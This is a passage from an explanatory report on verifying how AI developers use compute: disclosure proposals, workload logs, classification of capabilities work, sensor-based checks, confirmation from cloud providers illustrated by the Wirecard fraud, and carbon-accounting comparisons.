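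Engineers distinguish these counts with two measures of utilisation. Hardware FLOP utilisation includes every operation the chips performed, while model FLOP utilisation includes only those the finished model needed. In this example they are 50% and 33% respectively, and either figure is right if the auditor knows which measure it is. The European Commission's and the Frontier Model Forum's rules both exclude recomputation, so the developer could honestly declare 10^25 under either.

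An auditor can test the developer's explanation. The run's settings show whether engineers turned on recomputation, and a short test with it on and off would show how much time it adds. Recomputation processes the text a second time, which adds at most about a third to the operations a dense model needs, so the developer has to explain any larger gap some other way. If the run repeated steps after failures, the training log should show the step counter jumping backward at each restart, at times that match the scheduler's record of failed jobs.

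To rule out an undeclared run, the auditor should compare hours before comparing FLOP. No other job could use the 8.4 million hours, whether the chips were doing new or repeated work. If the auditor instead subtracted the declared 10^25 FLOP from the cluster's total, the remaining 5 × 10^24 FLOP would look like capacity for a hidden run.

### The proposals of November 2026

The most detailed public proposals for disclosing how a developer divides its compute also start from a log of jobs. They come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development and policy proposals. The group wants AI companies to slow down, or "pace", the development of more capable systems, and it thinks outsiders could check how they divide their compute.

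*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI development needs these verified reports, even if the plan doesn't limit compute directly. For example, if a company agreed not to use its newest model for internal research until nine months after training, an auditor could check every computer the company disclosed and still miss the model running on an undisclosed one.

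Lifland has medium confidence in his arguments. He would prefer the results to be public, but considers publication less necessary than the auditor's check. A company that regards the share of its compute spent on research as a trade secret could in principle show it only to an auditor and a regulator.

A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a four-step method a company might use to produce such a disclosure. The company logs its workloads, classifies and totals them, publishes the result, and has an outside auditor verify it.

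### Building the workload database

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep one database that accounts for all the compute it uses. Every entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | What the entry identifies | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
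| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal access key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The workloads it monitors |

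The links matter because AI agents can now start jobs themselves. If an employee asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 40 experiments, the auditor can follow the links from the conversation to the experiments, which might otherwise look unrelated to one another.

Transcripts are missing where a company has promised a customer not to store any data. For that traffic, the auditor would know which account used the model and how many tokens the model processed, but not what the work was. This gap could be large if many business customers ask for these terms.

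In Dean and Larsen's illustration of the database, one research job uses 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips and a customer's request uses 0.4 hours on Amazon's Trainium2. Another customer entry and the entry for a monitoring model each cover 41 million tokens. If the monitor was checking that customer's traffic, an auditor would expect the two numbers to match. The auditor could also compare tokens per chip-hour among entries for the same model and type of chip. An entry with many hours and very few tokens might be a mistake, or it might include work other than answering requests.

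### Adding up different chips

An hour on a GB200 isn't equivalent to an hour on a Trainium2, so the company has to convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen propose that it publish the conversion ratios. The choice of ratio can change the reported shares even if every entry in the log is correct.

A Trainium2 has about 67% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed but about 87% of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data. Peak speed usually matters more for training, while bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can answer requests. If a hypothetical company spends 100 million H100-hours on research and 100 million Trainium2-hours on customers, research is 60% of its compute when it converts Trainium2-hours to H100-hours by peak speed, and 54% when it converts by bandwidth. A company that wanted to report a smaller research share could choose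 bandwidth and defend the choice on technical grounds. An auditor should therefore recalculate the shares with other reasonable ratios, and object if the company changes its ratio from one report to the next.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

The company then sorts its workloads into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities", partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute that has any positive effect on what the company's models can do. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these purposes. Work that makes a model both more capable and safer counts as capabilities work.

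That rule decides many doubtful cases against the company, which is sensible when the company wants to appear to be pacing. It also makes the non-capabilities share smaller than the share most companies would call safety research. A developer could say that 10% of its compute goes to safety and publish a non-capabilities share of 4% without contradicting itself, if the other 6% also made its models more useful.

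Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact definition doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to make large capability gains. This condition is hard to check because the value of an experiment may become clear only months later. An auditor would have to decide whether to judge the experiment by what the researchers expected or by what they found.

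An earlier proposal from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), was more pessimistic about classification. It argued that a regulator would find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows much more about the work and most projects probably involve both. It proposed making companies publish all the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

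An auditor can check that a company published its results much more easily than judge how useful those results are. But the AI Futures Project recognised that companies might keep their best code out of the published experiments, which could make the safety research less relevant to the models they use. It suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute and raising it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement produced useful safety work without advancing capabilities too much.

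### Idle time

The last category is idle compute, which includes spare machines, out-of-service chips and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen have the company estimate it. An auditor should look closely at the estimation method, because a company could subtract its logged hours from its total capacity. Any job missing from the log would then appear as idle time, and the report would still add up to 100%.

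In the proposal's example, 7% of the compute is idle. For a developer with a billion H100-hours a year, that is 70 million hours, enough for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The auditor can use power readings to check whether those chips were idle. In the invented cluster described earlier, a chip draws 1.4 kilowatts when working and 0.4 when idle. At those rates, the developer would use about 1,330 gigawatt-hours in the year if 7% of its chips were idle and the rest worked throughout, and 1,400 if all of them worked throughout. The auditor could detect that 5% difference only with good meters and a reliable measurement of the energy used for cooling.

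### What the public would see

The example disclosure divides a company's compute as follows:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen add the 2% to capabilities research, bringing the capabilities total to 66%. This prevents a company from presenting the production of training data as customer service. In their example of a company that is pacing, the capabilities total falls to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51% and non-capabilities research to 11%.

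The proposed report would come out every two weeks. It would give the compute shares and the conversion ratios, explain how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would choose at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

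A sample of 30 is quite good at exposing widespread misclassification. If a fifth of the non-capabilities compute really belonged to capabilities work, and was spread over many projects, the chance that the sample would miss it entirely is about 0.1%. If only 5% was misclassified, that chance rises to about 21%. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise a misclassified project from the company's description of it. An auditor who can open the project's code and talk to the researchers would be more likely to recognise one.

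Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to appear in a document that exposes the company to punishment if the disclosure is false. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move the figures into financial disclosures or a report required by stronger regulation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about the price of half a million accelerator-hours at $2 each. False financial disclosures could make the company liable to investors for much more.

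According to the proposal, a legal duty would also improve companies' internal checks, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing a false report. The proposal still lists deception by executives and conspiracies that leaders don't know about as remaining risks. A company might also reach its target without lying, for instance if managers interpret each doubtful case in the most convenient way. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly state that they haven't misclassified capabilities work or moved it to compute outside the company.

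### What the auditor would have to test

According to Lifland, verification requires the auditor to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see.

The auditor could select jobs from the visible compute in proportion to their hours, open the code and data, and ask the owner what each job was for. Under the August proposal, auditors would have as much access as privileged employees. Financial records can help check the hours logged as serving customers, because a company bills most of its customers by the token. If the log shows 190 million hours of serving customers, but customer invoices and free users' traffic together account for only about 120 million, some of those hours were probably spent on other work.

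An auditor should also look for large jobs split into small ones to stay under a threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, derived a possible way to detect this practice from information that cloud providers could realistically have. In a developer's own database, shared code, shared datasets and the links between jobs would provide further clues, but they wouldn't help an auditor find a job that the developer left out of the database.

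Finding hidden compute requires evidence from outside the log. Lifland thinks that nearly every pacing plan needs a verified inventory of the company's compute as well as a verified allocation. An auditor could build the inventory from cloud contracts and invoices, serial numbers, leases and power records, then compare the capacity with the log's total for the same period. If the inventory shows 260 million hours and the log accounts for 250 million, including confirmed idle time, the company has to explain the other 10 million before the percentages are very informative.

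Work that another company does for the developer is harder to find because it may not appear in either total. The August proposal gave the example of an outside firm that uses AI to produce training data and sends it to the developer. It recommended that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers, and suggested interviewing whistleblowers as one way to check. An auditor could also search the supplier list for firms that sell data.

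### How large an error would remain

Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had promised to limit its research while competitors continued would be under great pressure to cheat. A diagram of the method shows seven possible attacks, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the public report. The last two are the use of outside compute and the misclassification of capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen count among the most worrying attacks.

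Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a result from a trial audit, so it deserves much less confidence than a measured error rate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the copy of the proposal on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any given detail.

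Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the claim. If it means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could easily confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay a rapid acceleration of AI progress by about a year. But with the same error, a company that reported 15% might have used 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

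With the same 6% error, an auditor could not confirm the non-capabilities share in the first example, which was only 4%, or rule out an undeclared run. For a company with a billion H100-hours a year, 6% is 60 million hours, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation. In a single two-week report, 6% would be only 2.3 million hours, less than half of what a run at the European threshold needs, but a run can continue for months.

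### Other ways to track a slowdown

The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, made a parallel proposal in August 2026. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company would move resources away from those activities, for example toward serving customers, only if it crossed the threshold. An auditor would need narrower categories than capabilities and non-capabilities. That might make classification easier, because a category such as "AI agents designing training methods without human review" describes an activity rather than its eventual effect.

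OpenAI has suggested measuring models instead of compute. thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure that could help with pacing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and a lower value means better predictions. It could reveal progress that a compute disclosure misses, since better algorithms can improve a model without more chip time. For the same reason, an auditor can't work out from perplexity how much compute a company used or what for.

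### Compute accounting, sensors and re-running

Researchers who study international agreements on AI call a stricter comparison "compute accounting". Someone independent of the developer measures the total compute used, the developer declares how much went to each use, and the declared amounts must add up to the measured total. If the developer omits a job from its log, the declared amounts will fall short. This gap wouldn't appear if the total also came from the log.

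Comparing declared compute with measured use only works if the measurement is precise. If inspectors measure 100 million H100-hours with an error of 3 million either way and the developer declares 97 million, the unexplained amount could be anything from zero to 6 million hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.6 million hours at 50% utilisation, so the inspectors couldn't rule one out. They would also have to test some of the declared jobs, because a developer could make the totals agree by declaring work that never took place.

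Sensors and partial re-running could supply both kinds of evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Network taps would capture evidence of what the chips were doing, and separate hardware would re-run workloads to check that they matched the developer's declaration. Re-running needn't take much compute. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 56,000 H100-hours. If 5% of the run's segments were false, a random check of 100 segments would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Chips don't always round numbers in the same way, so inspectors would have to allow small differences in the results without letting a dishonest developer exploit them.

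The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considered it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools weren't ready for an international treaty. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if an audit of a cooperative company counts as verification, because inspectors of a rival country's data centres would need to detect much more determined cheating. Cankaya is writing about inspections of a rival country and asks specialists to point out errors in his draft. An auditor today would still depend mainly on the developer's logs and check them against invoices, equipment and power use.

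## Confirmation from cloud providers and other third parties

Financial auditors often write to a client's bank, customer or supplier and ask for a direct reply, so that they don't have to rely on the client's files. They call this external confirmation. In a compute audit, the obvious party to ask is the cloud provider, because it metered the hours used.

### How auditors confirm a figure

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor chooses the items to confirm, sends the request directly to a third party who knows the answer, and receives the reply directly. If the third party sends its reply to the client by mistake, the auditor asks for it again. A reply given only by telephone counts as a non-response. The international standard, ISA 505, gives the auditor similar control, according to the text published by the Australian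 standard-setter, the AUASB.

A cloud provider's direct reply to the auditor is better evidence than an invoice forwarded by the developer, who could have edited it or left others out. The auditor still has to consider whether the provider is honest and careful, and whether anyone intercepted the reply. The PCAOB's warning signs of interception include a reply that comes from a different address, has no signature, or doesn't include the auditor's original request.

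The wording of the request also affects how reliable the reply is. Suppose a developer says it used 30 million H100-hours from one provider. If the auditor states that figure in the letter and asks the provider to confirm it, a busy employee may sign without checking. The auditor can instead leave the figure blank for the provider to fill in. If the provider writes 36 million, the extra 6 million H100-hours are enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Blank forms take more effort to answer, so fewer recipients return them.

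An auditor may also look up the figures in the third party's own system. The *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, includes this in its definition of confirmation. The draft warns that such access may show that amounts are accurate without showing that they are complete. Read-only access to a billing console has this weakness.

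### Wirecard's trustee

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that confirmation can fail even when an auditor asks for it. Wirecard claimed to hold cash in escrow accounts in Asia, and its auditor, EY, accepted evidence of the money for years. The claimed balance grew from about €150 million at the end of 2015 to €1.9 billion by June 2020, when Wirecard disclosed that the money did not exist.

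According to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), EY wrote in early 2016 to Citadelle, the supposed trustee in Singapore. Citadelle's director truthfully replied that it held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. EY then asked Wirecard to clarify, and Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would follow. Citadelle emailed Wirecard the same day to say that it did hold the €150 million, and later told EY the same.

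EY had received a correct answer but let its client, Wirecard, arrange a new one. It should have taken the contradiction back to Citadelle directly, and also asked the bank that supposedly held the accounts.

Better control of the correspondence with Citadelle might not have been enough in later years, because Citadelle was helping to deceive EY. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive who became the main prosecution witness, testified that he forged bank statements and confirmations, which Citadelle then sent to EY. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not check directly with the bank, OCBC, between 2016 and 2018. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

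EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports that one of its auditors testified that doing so complied with auditing rules. Even if that is right, being barred from asking the bank would have been a reason to give the trustee's letters less weight. Wirecard later claimed that the money had moved to the Philippines. Senior managers at the banks there told EY in interviews that the account certificates were "spurious".

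A Singapore court convicted Citadelle's director in September 2025 over 13 false confirmation letters covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts* (2026). He received ten years in prison, and a British businessman who had helped him received six and a half (The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026)). Wirecard's former chief executive and former head of accounting, on trial in Munich, deny involvement in the fraud. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Krone's *Wirecard-Urteil soll am 14. Jänner fallen*.

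A compute auditor should therefore write to the company that runs the machines, because a letter in which a broker says it arranged 20,000 chips for the developer is the same kind of evidence as a letter from Citadelle.

### What to ask a cloud provider

To measure compute, an auditor needs to ask third parties about the whole period. Financial auditors commonly ask what one company owed another on the last day of the year, but that balance is nearly useless for this purpose. A developer that has paid all its invoices owes nothing on 31 December, whether it used 1 million accelerator-hours that year or 100 million.

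| Item to request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| All accounts of the parent company and every company it controls, including closed accounts | A subsidiary or account missing from the developer's records |
| Accelerator-hours by chip type and month | Hours in the wrong period, or the wrong peak speed in the FLOP calculation |
| Reserved hours and used hours | Capacity that the developer paid for but didn't run |
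| Credits and free capacity | Compute with no matching payment |
| Amounts billed, prepaid and outstanding | Differences from the ledger and bank statements |
| Discounts, side agreements and capacity exchanged for shares or data | Prices that don't reflect the amount of compute |
| Capacity supplied through resellers, where the provider knows the final user | Usage recorded under another company's name |

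The auditor should attach a list of the group's legal entities to the confirmation request and ask whether the provider knows of others. Without the list, the provider's employee might search only for the developer's trading name and miss a research subsidiary with its own contract. The provider should state which names it searched, what period the search covered, and whether its figures count machines or individual chips.

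To look for undeclared compute, the auditor should also write to large providers that the developer says it doesn't use. A reply of "no accounts" is useful evidence, though only about that provider and the names in the request. There are too many small providers to ask all of them, so the auditor would need to use bank payments and the supplier list to decide which to ask.

When a developer controls its own chips, the auditor can send similar requests to other companies. A landlord can confirm how much power it supplied, an electricity company can confirm the metered energy, and a server manufacturer can confirm the serial numbers of the servers it shipped. None of them is likely to know how much computing the chips did.

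### What providers record

In early 2024, Heim and colleagues surveyed what data cloud providers collect, using conversations with providers and the privacy policies of companies including AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and CoreWeave. They found that providers already collected most of what they would need to estimate a customer's compute use.

| Information | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
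|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and network traffic of a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Some did | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

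Billing formats in 2026 still include hardware and hours, so an auditor can expect a provider to have that data. The auditor should ask early about other technical records, because a provider that uses chip readings only to find faults has little reason to keep them for a year.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to convert these records into FLOP. A "theoretical" estimate multiplies the hours the customer had the machines by their peak speed and an assumed utilisation. An "empirical" estimate uses measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip executed or the data moving in and out of its memory. The empirical estimate is more precise, but the provider may need special software on the customer's machines to produce it.

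A provider may also be able to confirm what kind of work a customer ran. In one study that Heim and colleagues describe, a program used readings from individual machines to identify which of ten model designs each AI job used, with 95% accuracy. Accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and a customer might disguise its work. Even a 5% error rate would be too high to justify accusing a developer of hiding a training run, but the program's classifications could help an auditor decide which jobs to examine.

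### A twice-yearly report from the provider

The most specific proposal for using these records comes from Avellar and Grunewald. They wrote it for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. BIS might one day allow foreign cloud companies to buy American chips only if they limit how much compute they supply to certain customers, and it would then need to check the limit. The proposed "compute provisioning audit" has four steps:

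1. The provider collects its records of which clusters each customer had, along with billing or usage data and, where available, utilisation and power readings.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP from the chips' peak speed, utilisation, active time and number.
3. It adds up all the customer's jobs and compares them with the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. It reports each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year, with supporting records.

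The provider carries out all four steps, so despite the name this is closer to a provider's declaration than an independent audit. An auditor who received the report would still have to recalculate some of the totals and trace them to the original records. The comparison in the third step would catch a job that the provider billed but left out of the total, though not free capacity missing from both records.

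If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it apply a default rate to the billed hours or infer compute from power use. The default could determine whether a customer appears to have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because 5 million H100-hours are 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.07 × 10^25 at 60%. A regulator checking an upper limit should choose a high default and let customers submit measurements to show that they used less.

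Reporting twice a year could also let a long run go unnoticed. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from late May to early August could appear as 6 × 10^24 FLOP in each of two reports. The reader would have to add the two figures together, and by then the training would be over. Monthly totals within each report would make such a run easier to see.

Avellar and Grunewald classify the method as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to check export controls, though the technology exists. They rate its effectiveness as medium and the access it requires as "relatively invasive". To limit the intrusion, they suggest covering only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of accelerator-hours per quarter. BIS has no system yet for accrediting the outside auditors who might receive the reports.

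### Work spread over several providers

If a developer splits a large training run across several providers, each can answer honestly without seeing that the run is large. Suppose a developer trains a model in four stages, each on 10,000 H100s at a different provider for 140 hours. At 50% utilisation, each provider supplies about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the whole run reaches it.

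Heim and colleagues recommend that providers monitor how fast a customer can compute as well as its total compute. In this example, each provider would see a cluster large enough to reach the threshold in a little over three weeks, even though the customer left after six days. That would be a good reason to ask the customer what it was training, though it isn't evidence of a violation. If chips at different providers trained the model at the same time, they would have to exchange data. Providers meter traffic entering and leaving their clusters, so an auditor could look for large transfers between providers.

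An auditor with the developer's permission can add up the compute use confirmed by all the providers it knows about, but finding a provider the developer didn't mention is much harder. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing platform for cloud providers, modelled on the way financial institutions share signs of fraud. For example, if two providers found that they served companies with the same owner, they could report the combined use. Heim and colleagues also want such sharing, with methods that protect customers' privacy.

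The platform would depend on providers knowing who their customers are. Two companies with different names and addresses would look unrelated unless somebody checked who owned them. Banks already check high-risk customers more thoroughly, and Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same for the few customers that rent enough chips to train the largest models. A well-funded company that wanted to hide its identity could still make these checks difficult.

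When a developer rents chips through a reseller, the usage and the developer's name may be in different companies' records. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips from a large provider and passes 6,000 on to the developer, the large provider knows how long all 10,000 ran but may know only the reseller's name. The auditor should ask the reseller which machines the developer had, then ask the provider to confirm the hours for those machines. A dishonest reseller could still attribute the developer's machines to someone else, but it couldn't easily change the total hours.

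Some intermediaries only transmit the auditor's confirmation requests and the replies. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test these intermediaries' controls and determine whether the client could override them. For instance, if a developer owned or paid the cloud-management company that ran the confirmation website, the auditor might have to contact the cloud provider directly.

### Confidentiality and refusals

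A cloud provider owes its customers confidentiality, so it will probably want the developer's written permission before it answers an auditor. The FRC draft notes that some third parties reply only when a request contains the client's authorisation. The developer could therefore block the evidence by withholding its permission.

In a financial audit, if the client refuses to let the auditor ask a third party for confirmation, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, look for evidence that the reasons are valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and try to get the information another way. If the refusal is unreasonable, or no other evidence is good enough, the auditor must tell the client's board or its equivalent and consider the effect on the audit opinion, as the British accountancy body ICAEW explains in *External confirmations in an ISA audit*.

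If a developer objected that a provider's reply would reveal the developer's negotiated prices, the provider could leave the prices out, as with a billing export. If the developer still refused to let the provider confirm the hours, the wish to keep prices secret would not explain the refusal.

A developer may eventually be able to prove facts about the work itself without showing its code. Some modern chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the program it ran. Heim and colleagues considered this approach promising but noted that researchers had done little to extend it to proving facts about training, such as how much compute a run used.

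### Providers with a stake in the developer

Confirmation is most valuable when the third party has nothing to gain from a false answer. Some of the largest compute suppliers don't meet that condition. Microsoft sells computing capacity to OpenAI, but it also owns part of the company and receives a share of its sales. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it compute.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud providers and the AI developers they partner with have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. There is no evidence that Microsoft or Amazon has done so. A large listed company would also risk a great deal by helping a developer hide one training run. But if a law delayed the release of models above a compute threshold, a provider with shares in the developer could lose money by truthfully reporting the developer's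 compute use.

Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should consider a third party's bias when choosing whom to ask for confirmation. If they can't find anyone suitable, they must use other evidence. For compute, auditors could check the confirmed hours and the payments against the contract price, as with a billing export. They could also ask for power readings from the cluster, or get the confirmation from a department that doesn't manage the partnership.

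Heim and colleagues suggest further remedies that only governments could put in place. These include spot checks on providers, a register of advanced chips, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, licences that require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

When a developer and its provider belong to the same group, the auditor can't obtain an external confirmation. A letter from Google's cloud business about Google DeepMind, for example, would be internal evidence. SpaceX's records are external evidence about the compute it supplies to Anthropic, but internal evidence about the models it trains itself.

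### What the law requires of providers

Providers keep billing records for ordinary business and tax reasons, but few rules require them to record how much AI compute each customer uses.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What a provider must or would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| US conditions for "Data Center Validated End Users", operators approved to receive controlled chips | In force | Keep an inventory of chips and report twice a year |
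| US controls on helping to train models for certain weapons or military-intelligence uses | In force | Get a licence if it knows that its services support such uses for companies based in countries under a US arms embargo |
| EU reporting on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | First reports due in 2024 | Report power, energy use and data traffic |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Would have had to report very large clusters and large training runs by foreign customers |
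| US Commerce Department's customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024 | Verify foreign customers' identities and report their large training runs |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill before Congress in July 2026 | Follow any rules BIS made on remote access to advanced chips |
| Compute provisioning audits | Researchers' proposal | Report each covered customer's FLOP twice a year |

As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, according to Avellar and Grunewald. BIS could still add conditions on cloud use when it licensed a chip export. The inventory duty would help an auditor establish how many chips an approved operator had, but not which customers used them. The European reports similarly describe data centres but not their customers.

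Governments can sometimes compel a provider to hand over more. The US passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 so that its authorities could obtain data that American providers store abroad. A private auditor has no such power, and the California, New York and Illinois laws described earlier don't oblige a cloud provider to answer an auditor's letter, because they place their duties on developers.

An auditor should agree with the developer on access to third parties before accepting the work. The audit contract could require the developer to authorise every provider, reseller and landlord to reply to the auditor, including any the auditor discovers later. The developer could also add a clause to its cloud contracts obliging the provider to reply within, say, 30 days. If the developer waited until the audit had started to arrange this, a provider with no legal duty to reply could decline.

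## How comparable records have performed in other audits

Auditors in other fields have spent decades working out physical quantities from accounts, invoices and logs. Companies estimate the greenhouse gas emissions caused by the things they buy, nuclear inspectors check that no plutonium is missing, and American tax officials check how much of a company's spending went on research. An auditor of compute can learn something from each field, though none is a close match.

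### Carbon emissions from cloud services

A company that rents cloud servers indirectly causes greenhouse gas emissions at power stations and chip factories it doesn't own. Carbon accountants call these "scope 3" emissions, and most companies that report them follow the GHG Protocol, a set of international accounting standards. Its *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2022) gives four ways to estimate emissions from purchased goods and services, each with a rough equivalent in a compute audit.

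| Method | Carbon calculation | Closest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-specific | Quantity bought × the supplier's own emissions per unit | Metered hours × measured operations per hour |
| Hybrid | Supplier's data where available, averages for the rest | Metered hours from large providers, estimates for small ones |
| Average-data | Quantity bought × industry average per unit | Metered hours × assumed utilisation |
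| Spend-based | Money spent × industry average per dollar | Spending ÷ average price per hour |

The guidance lists the methods in order of how specific they are to the supplier, but says companies needn't always prefer the most specific one. A supplier's own figure can be specific but wrong. For a first pass, GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* suggests using rough estimates and industry averages to find the purchases that matter most. A compute auditor could similarly use spending to decide which providers to examine first.

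*Enhancing Scope 3 Emissions Estimations for Cloud Computing* (Choi and Potorke, 2026) compared two of these methods on cloud purchases by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Choi and Potorke were master's students. MIT estimated its cloud emissions by multiplying spending by 0.077 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar. Choi and Potorke applied that factor to MIT's invoices from AWS and compared the result with the emissions AWS reported.

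| Period | From spending | AWS figure, location-based | AWS figure, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 1,140 tonnes | 236 tonnes | 144 tonnes |
| February 2024 to June 2025 | 1,331 tonnes | 283 tonnes | 172 tonnes |

For the year to June 2025, the estimate from spending was 4.8 times one AWS figure and 7.9 times the other. It was higher in every month, so the errors didn't cancel out over the year.

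Part of the gap exists because the invoices covered all of MIT's AWS accounts, while the AWS data covered only the largest. If that account made up half the spending, its share of the spending estimate would be 570 tonnes and the first ratio would fall to 2.4. The gap would disappear if the account made up only about a fifth of the spending. Choi and Potorke acknowledge the mismatch, but they couldn't correct it because MIT's computing department didn't work with them. They eventually got the emissions figures from AWS but couldn't check the usage behind them. An outside auditor who faced the same obstacles would have to limit the conclusion to that one account.

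The invoices were also a poor guide to timing. The spending estimate jumped in October 2024 and March 2025, while the emissions AWS reported stayed fairly steady. Choi and Potorke think MIT had received bills covering several periods at once. Bills like these could produce a false alarm if an auditor looked for a training run by searching for months with unusually high invoices.

Until mid-2024, MIT's staff also put most AWS invoices in the wrong category, recording them as "software maintenance" instead of "cloud computing". In the 2023 financial year, this affected about $11.0 million of spending, or 847 tonnes of emissions by MIT's own factor. Each purchaser chose the category, and nobody reviewed the choice centrally. Reported cloud emissions rose sharply when staff began using the right category, at least partly because of the relabelling. MIT had no obvious reason to hide these purchases,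 so an auditor should expect similar gaps in even an honest developer's accounts.

Choi and Potorke recommend the hybrid method. For the year to June 2025, they combined AWS's figures with spending estimates for 88 smaller suppliers and got a total of 528 to 618 tonnes. Estimating AWS's share from spending as well would have given roughly 1,520 tonnes. A compute auditor could make the same compromise if the small suppliers together couldn't have provided enough chips for the run in question.

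AWS's figures also need some caution. The table's two columns describe the same usage, but the location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid (AWS, *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool now includes location-based emissions*, 2025), while the market-based figure also accounts for the renewable energy that AWS buys. The choice of definition changes the result by a factor of 1.6, much as the choice of counting rule changes a training run's total.

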